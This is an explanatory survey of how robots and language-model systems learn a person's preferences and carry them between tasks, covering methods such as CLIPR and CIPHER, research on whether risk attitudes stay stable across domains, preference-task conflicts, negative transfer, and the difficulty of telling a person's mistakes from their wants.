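CIPHER carries preferences between tasks by assuming that similar texts call for similar preferences, using a pretrained language model to measure similarity. The test mixed all the document types from the start, so it does not show how CIPHER would handle a new type. CIPHER would apply the preferences from whichever old documents were most similar. If the woman's first letter to her physiotherapist mentions her shoulder, CIPHER might write it in the casual style she uses when complaining about her shoulder to friends.

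### Rules that apply to every task

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, write the preferences as one list of rules for all decisions. Their system, CLIPR, works as follows:

1. A language model receives example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no information about which one the user prefers. It works out how the responses differ and asks the user about those differences.
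2. It turns the conversation into numbered rules, such as always serving drinks cold.
3. It uses the rules to choose responses to new requests, and the user accepts or corrects each choice.
4. If accuracy in the latest batch of requests falls unusually far below the average, the model may ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current rules on the requests it has handled since the last revision.

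In most tests, "unusually far" meant more than 1.5 standard deviations. If five batches have accuracies of 90, 80, 90, 80 and 50 per cent, the average is 78 and the standard deviation is about 15. The last batch is 28 points below average, which exceeds the threshold of about 22 points, so CLIPR checks whether the rules need changing.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with several other methods on three datasets. One of these methods, GATE, asks questions similar to CLIPR's but keeps the conversation instead of turning it into rules. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over up to four language models.

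| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
| CIPHER (better version) | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| GATE | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| Examples with the correct answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

CLIPR had the highest average on all three, though its lead over using examples with correct answers was tiny on kitchen requests. In tidying, its accuracy varied widely between language models. It used up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Rules written by one language model often worked about as well with another. These tests used one invented set of preferences per dataset, and a language model played the user.

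Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER. On kitchen requests like the examples, CLIPR was right 84.0 per cent of the time, GATE 69.5 and CIPHER 61.4. The other 41 requests involved new objects or occasions, or had nothing to do with kitchens. On these, CLIPR was right 87.3 per cent of the time, GATE 85.3 and CIPHER 80.5, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

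Surprisingly, all three methods did better on the unfamiliar requests. A version of the test with simulated users may explain why. Without any information about the user, the language models chose correctly for 79 per cent of the unfamiliar requests, compared with 55 per cent of the familiar ones. General knowledge was enough to answer most of the unfamiliar requests, so knowing a person's preferences could improve the result only a little. CLIPR also received corrections as it went along, so the study doesn't measure how well the rules would do in a new kind of task with no feedback.

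Rules in plain language could still suit the woman's household better than most of the other links. Given a rule against making her reach up, a language model could infer that a high washing line is a problem, even if no feature recorded the line's height and no earlier task involved one. But the rule's wording depends on the questions CLIPR asks, which depend on the example requests the designer provides. If none of the examples involves exercise, CLIPR may never ask about it, and then the rule will have no exception for the prescribed stretches.

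## Whether a person's preferences stay the same across tasks

A rule learned in the kitchen, such as "don't make her reach up", helps with the laundry only if the woman minds reaching up in both tasks. Every method that shares information between tasks assumes that something about the person stays the same, whether that is θ in the additive model, the mean of a distribution or a list of weights. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption for attitudes to risk, which they can compare across insurance, investments, health and sport.

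### Attitudes to risk

In 2004 the aluminium company Alcoa offered many of its American employees a new set of benefits. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) compares six choices that 12,752 of these employees made. Five were about insurance, and the sixth was how to divide retirement savings between safe and risky funds. The options within each choice differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee took on, so the researchers could rank the employees from most to least cautious on each choice and check how well the six rankings agreed.

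| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement savings | 0.06 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.19 |

The square of the correlation between two rankings is the share of the variation in one that the other predicts. This share is 35 per cent for the two kinds of disability insurance, less than 4 per cent for an average pair, and almost zero for health insurance and savings. Preferences therefore carried over well only between very similar decisions. Even so, an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as age, pay and other personal details did.

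Correlations between choices probably understate how stable the underlying attitudes are, because each choice had only a few options and people make mistakes. The link between health insurance and savings was stronger among older and better-paid employees, who may make fewer mistakes with money. In a second test, Einav and colleagues allowed the general level of caution to differ between kinds of choice, and found that just over 30 per cent of employees made six choices that could all have come from one consistent attitude.

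Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether the same amount of risk aversion, not just the same place in a ranking, could explain a household's choices in both car and home insurance. They rejected this hypothesis and found that many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. But the test assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim. A household that overestimates the chance of a burglary would look more risk-averse about its home than it is.

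A robot can cope with a change in the general level if it has data from other people. If the woman protects her shoulder more than nine in ten people do while cooking, the robot can guess that she is also near the cautious end for laundry, and use data on other people doing laundry to convert that rank into minutes. Her rank would still be useful even though a fixed θ of −3 per reach would be wrong. However, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) found that households kept their rank only across insurance choices with stakes of similar size, so the robot may learn little about her attitude to falling off a ladder from her attitude to dropping a plate.

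### A general part and several specific parts

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a whole day of tests (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). The 39 measures included questionnaires, games that mostly paid real money, and reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The researchers fitted a model much like the additive one, with one general factor that could affect every measure and seven specific factors for areas such as health, finance and traffic.

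Together, the factors explained 31 per cent of the variation in the measures. The general factor accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. It was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between two sessions six months apart for the 109 people who came back. So people have a lasting attitude to risk that applies in many parts of life, but most of the variation in any one measure comes from something else.

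The general factor explained almost nothing about how people played the games. Results from different games had an average correlation of only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the questionnaires. People often played differently six months later, but correcting for this noise showed that it did not fully explain the low correlations. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), which covers 358 measures, also found that behavioural measures were considerably less stable over time than self-reports.

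This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on behaviour. But a household robot can watch months of ordinary life, which the games cannot capture. Reports of everyday risky activities did correlate with the general factor, so watching many ordinary days may reveal more about a person than one staged test. The results also suggest the robot should ask the woman about her preferences as well as watch her.

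### The same dislike with different beliefs

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked students how likely they were to take financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. They counted students who scored more than one standard deviation above the average in a domain as risk-seeking there, and those more than one below it as risk-averse. Of 116 students, none was risk-averse in all five domains and only four were risk-seeking in all five. Weber and colleagues concluded that risk-taking depends heavily on the domain.

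The same figures also show some consistency. In each domain, about 15 per cent of the students were risk-averse and 15 per cent risk-seeking. If the domains were unrelated, about 33 of the 116 students would have been risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another, but only two were. Most students were near the average in some domains and leaned the same way in the rest.

Weber and colleagues also asked students how dangerous each activity seemed and how much they expected to gain from it. After taking these answers into account, they found that 99 students disliked risk in at least one domain and were neutral in the others. Only three were attracted to risk in any domain. Someone who goes bungee jumping but never gambles may dislike danger in both cases but believe that jumping is safe. How much a student disliked risk in one domain did not predict how much they disliked it in another,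 though each estimate came from only ten activities and was probably imprecise.

The weight on high reaches likewise combines how much pain the woman expects with how much she dislikes pain. Say she expects 1.5 units of pain from a reach and would wait 2 minutes to avoid each unit. The robot then observes a penalty of 3 minutes. If she expects only 0.1 units from carrying the shopping, it observes a penalty of 0.2 minutes, although she dislikes pain just as much. If the robot asks her which movements hurt, it can keep her dislike of pain fixed and change only the expected pain.

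All this evidence concerns risk, and other preferences may be more or less stable. Her stiff shoulder affects her in every room, so her dislike of reaching may well be more stable than her attitude to risk, while her wish for company as she works may be less so.

### When a preference conflicts with the task

A task should sometimes override even a perfectly stable preference, as the prescribed stretches override her dislike of raising her arm. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes such conflicts in a benchmark of 312 simulated robot-arm tasks. The robot receives both the task and the preference in words, for example to put a mug on the table and to keep away from the stove, so it only has to apply the preference, not infer it.

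Without special training, the best of the six robot models Li and colleagues tested completed 97.6 per cent of the tasks that came without a preference. When the instructions included a preference, the model scored only 37.9 per cent for satisfying it. Training on demonstrations raised this score to 82.5 per cent, but it fell to 28.4 per cent when the researchers rearranged the scene and kept the task and preference the same. Results were also poor when both the scene and the task changed. With the same number of demonstrations, varying the scenes helped more than repeating the task in a few of them. Including demonstrations without the preference also helped, probably because they showed which parts of the behaviour came from the preference and which from the task.

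Preferences learned together can be hard to separate. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a policy on preference A alone and on A and B together, then tested it on B alone. It completed the task in 37.5 per cent of attempts but never satisfied B. If a reward is an explicit sum of terms for each preference, A's term can be subtracted to leave B's, but a policy trained end to end may not learn to separate them this way.

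When the preference and the task conflicted, the policy completed the task in 33.3 per cent of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2 per cent, and did neither in 37.5 per cent. Li and colleagues treat completing the task as correct, which suits the stretches but not a chore that would injure the woman. The additive model can settle each case by weighing the value of the goal against the penalty, provided the robot knows both. An instruction in words usually includes neither number, so the robot should often ask, but the benchmark does not test asking.

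Other preferences stop applying because the reason for them is gone. The woman opens the kitchen window whenever she fries onions, to let out the smoke. If the robot concludes that she likes open windows, it will open one while she irons and let in the cold. The robot can't tell from recordings of her frying why she opens the window, but it could from a single remark about the smoke.

### Detecting negative transfer

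Cases like these can lead to negative transfer, which one can measure as

(error on the new task with the other tasks' data) − (error without them)

A positive result means that the other tasks did harm. To check for this during the stretches, the robot can fit one model to her stretching choices alone and another to her choices in both stretches and chores, then use each to predict her next choices. Only the choices on which the models disagree help show which is better. If there are eight of these and the single-task model is right on at least seven, the robot has good reason to drop the chore data or give it less weight. If the models were equally good, this would happen only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

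With only three disagreements, however, three out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. Negative transfer is therefore hardest to detect at the start of a new task, when the robot depends most on what it learned from old tasks. Until the robot has enough evidence, it can ask the person before acting on an old preference that matters a lot.

The comparison should cover each kind of task separately, because an average can hide worse results on some of them. Li and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations of preferences and another on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations. The figures are scores for how well each policy satisfied three kinds of preference.

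| Training data | How to move | How to handle objects | Which object to use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 82.5 |
| Preferences and ordinary demonstrations | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 84.5 |

The overall score rose slightly, but the score for preferences about movement fell by 19 points, and those preferences may matter most to a woman with a bad shoulder. The error estimates cover only repeated tests of the same trained policies, so repeating the training might change the size of this drop.

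### Mistakes that look like preferences

Observing a person in more tasks helps the robot separate what is specific to one task from what stays the same in her behavior across all of them. But if she makes the same mistake in every task, the additional tasks don't help the robot distinguish that mistake from what she wants.

Suppose her shoulder healed months ago, but she still expects every high reach to hurt. She avoids reaching when she cooks, hangs up laundry and waters the plants. With each task, the robot becomes more confident that θ contains −3 per reach. It fetches everything for her, so she never discovers that she has recovered.

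Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many rewards, and allowing for mistakes makes the problem much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of two unknowns:

policy = planner(reward)

The planner is whatever procedure a person uses to turn wants into actions, including any biases. The robot sees only the policy, and at least three explanations fit a woman who never reaches up:

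- She dislikes reaching, and her planner picks the best plan.
- She likes reaching, and her planner picks the worst plan.
- She has no preferences at all, and her planner simply avoids high reaches.

Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour in every possible task, so more recordings cannot rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd. The robot should also help differently depending on which explanation is true, because under the second one it should encourage her to reach.

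Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what they want. An instruction to pick the worst plan is hardly longer than one to pick the best, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite of what they pursue and always picks the worst plan is almost as simple as the explanation that they want what they pursue and always pick the best. The true explanation may be more complicated than either, since it has to describe both what a person wants and how they go wrong. The robot therefore needs some assumption about people that it cannot get from their behaviour.

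Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried adding such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They assumed that a person plans in the same way in every task, so that many tasks together can reveal the planner. They also needed a second assumption and tried two:

1. The robot knows the true reward in some of the tasks. It trains a network to imitate the person's planning there, then looks for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks.
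2. The person's planning is close to optimal. The network first learns to plan optimally, and training then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

In small simulated worlds where demonstrators had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, learning how the demonstrators planned could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. The paper recommends combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

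For the woman, a task with a known reward might be one where a physiotherapist has confirmed that reaching is painless and only time matters to her. If she still waits 3 minutes to avoid a reach, the robot can treat the wait as a mistake and correct for it in her other chores. This works only if she makes the same mistake in all of them. There is some reason to doubt that she would, since people who played one of Frey and colleagues' risk games boldly often played the next one cautiously.

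The robot could also tell her what the physiotherapist found and ask whether she still wants help. Her answer is behaviour too, so taking it at face value is another assumption, but a much more reasonable one than supposing she always picks the worst plan.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, distinguish between ambitious and narrow value learning. The ambitious aim is to learn what people ultimately value, well enough to judge any situation, including ones no human has faced. The narrow aim is only to produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain. These are the ends of a continuous range. A system that learns what the woman likes for dinner is very narrow, while one that helps her achieve her goals in life is much closer to the ambitious aim.

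Nearly all work on learning preferences is narrow in this sense. Even methods designed to transfer rewards, such as adversarial IRL, aim to handle fairly small changes, such as a robot losing the use of two legs. A robot that moves from stretching to cooking and then to gardening has to cover a wider domain.

This might work because a reward should take less information to describe than all the behaviour it leads to, which should make it easier to learn. But neural networks tend to extrapolate badly, and a reward that is a neural network has the same weakness. Large language models have weakened this objection for ordinary chores. Their training data already describe laundry in detail, even if they include nothing about how a particular household does it. The objection still applies to robots that have to turn a preference into movement, as the drop from 82.5 to 28.4 per cent in rearranged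 scenes shows.

A second difficulty is that people may not yet have a preference about a truly new situation, and better networks would not change that. If someone offers the woman a powered sleeve that lifts her arm painlessly but sometimes moves it before she has decided to move, she may not know whether she wants it. Her past choices don't contain the answer, because she has never had to think about the question.

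The narrow approach doesn't claim to know such answers. The robot keeps learning as her priorities change, and when her words and actions conflict, it tells her and accepts her decision. This works as long as she can understand the conflict, as she can with shelves and stretches. While the robot is unsure, it can choose actions that are easy to undo. On the first evening in a new kitchen, it could leave the clean plates on the counter, where she can reach them and still decide which shelf she wants.
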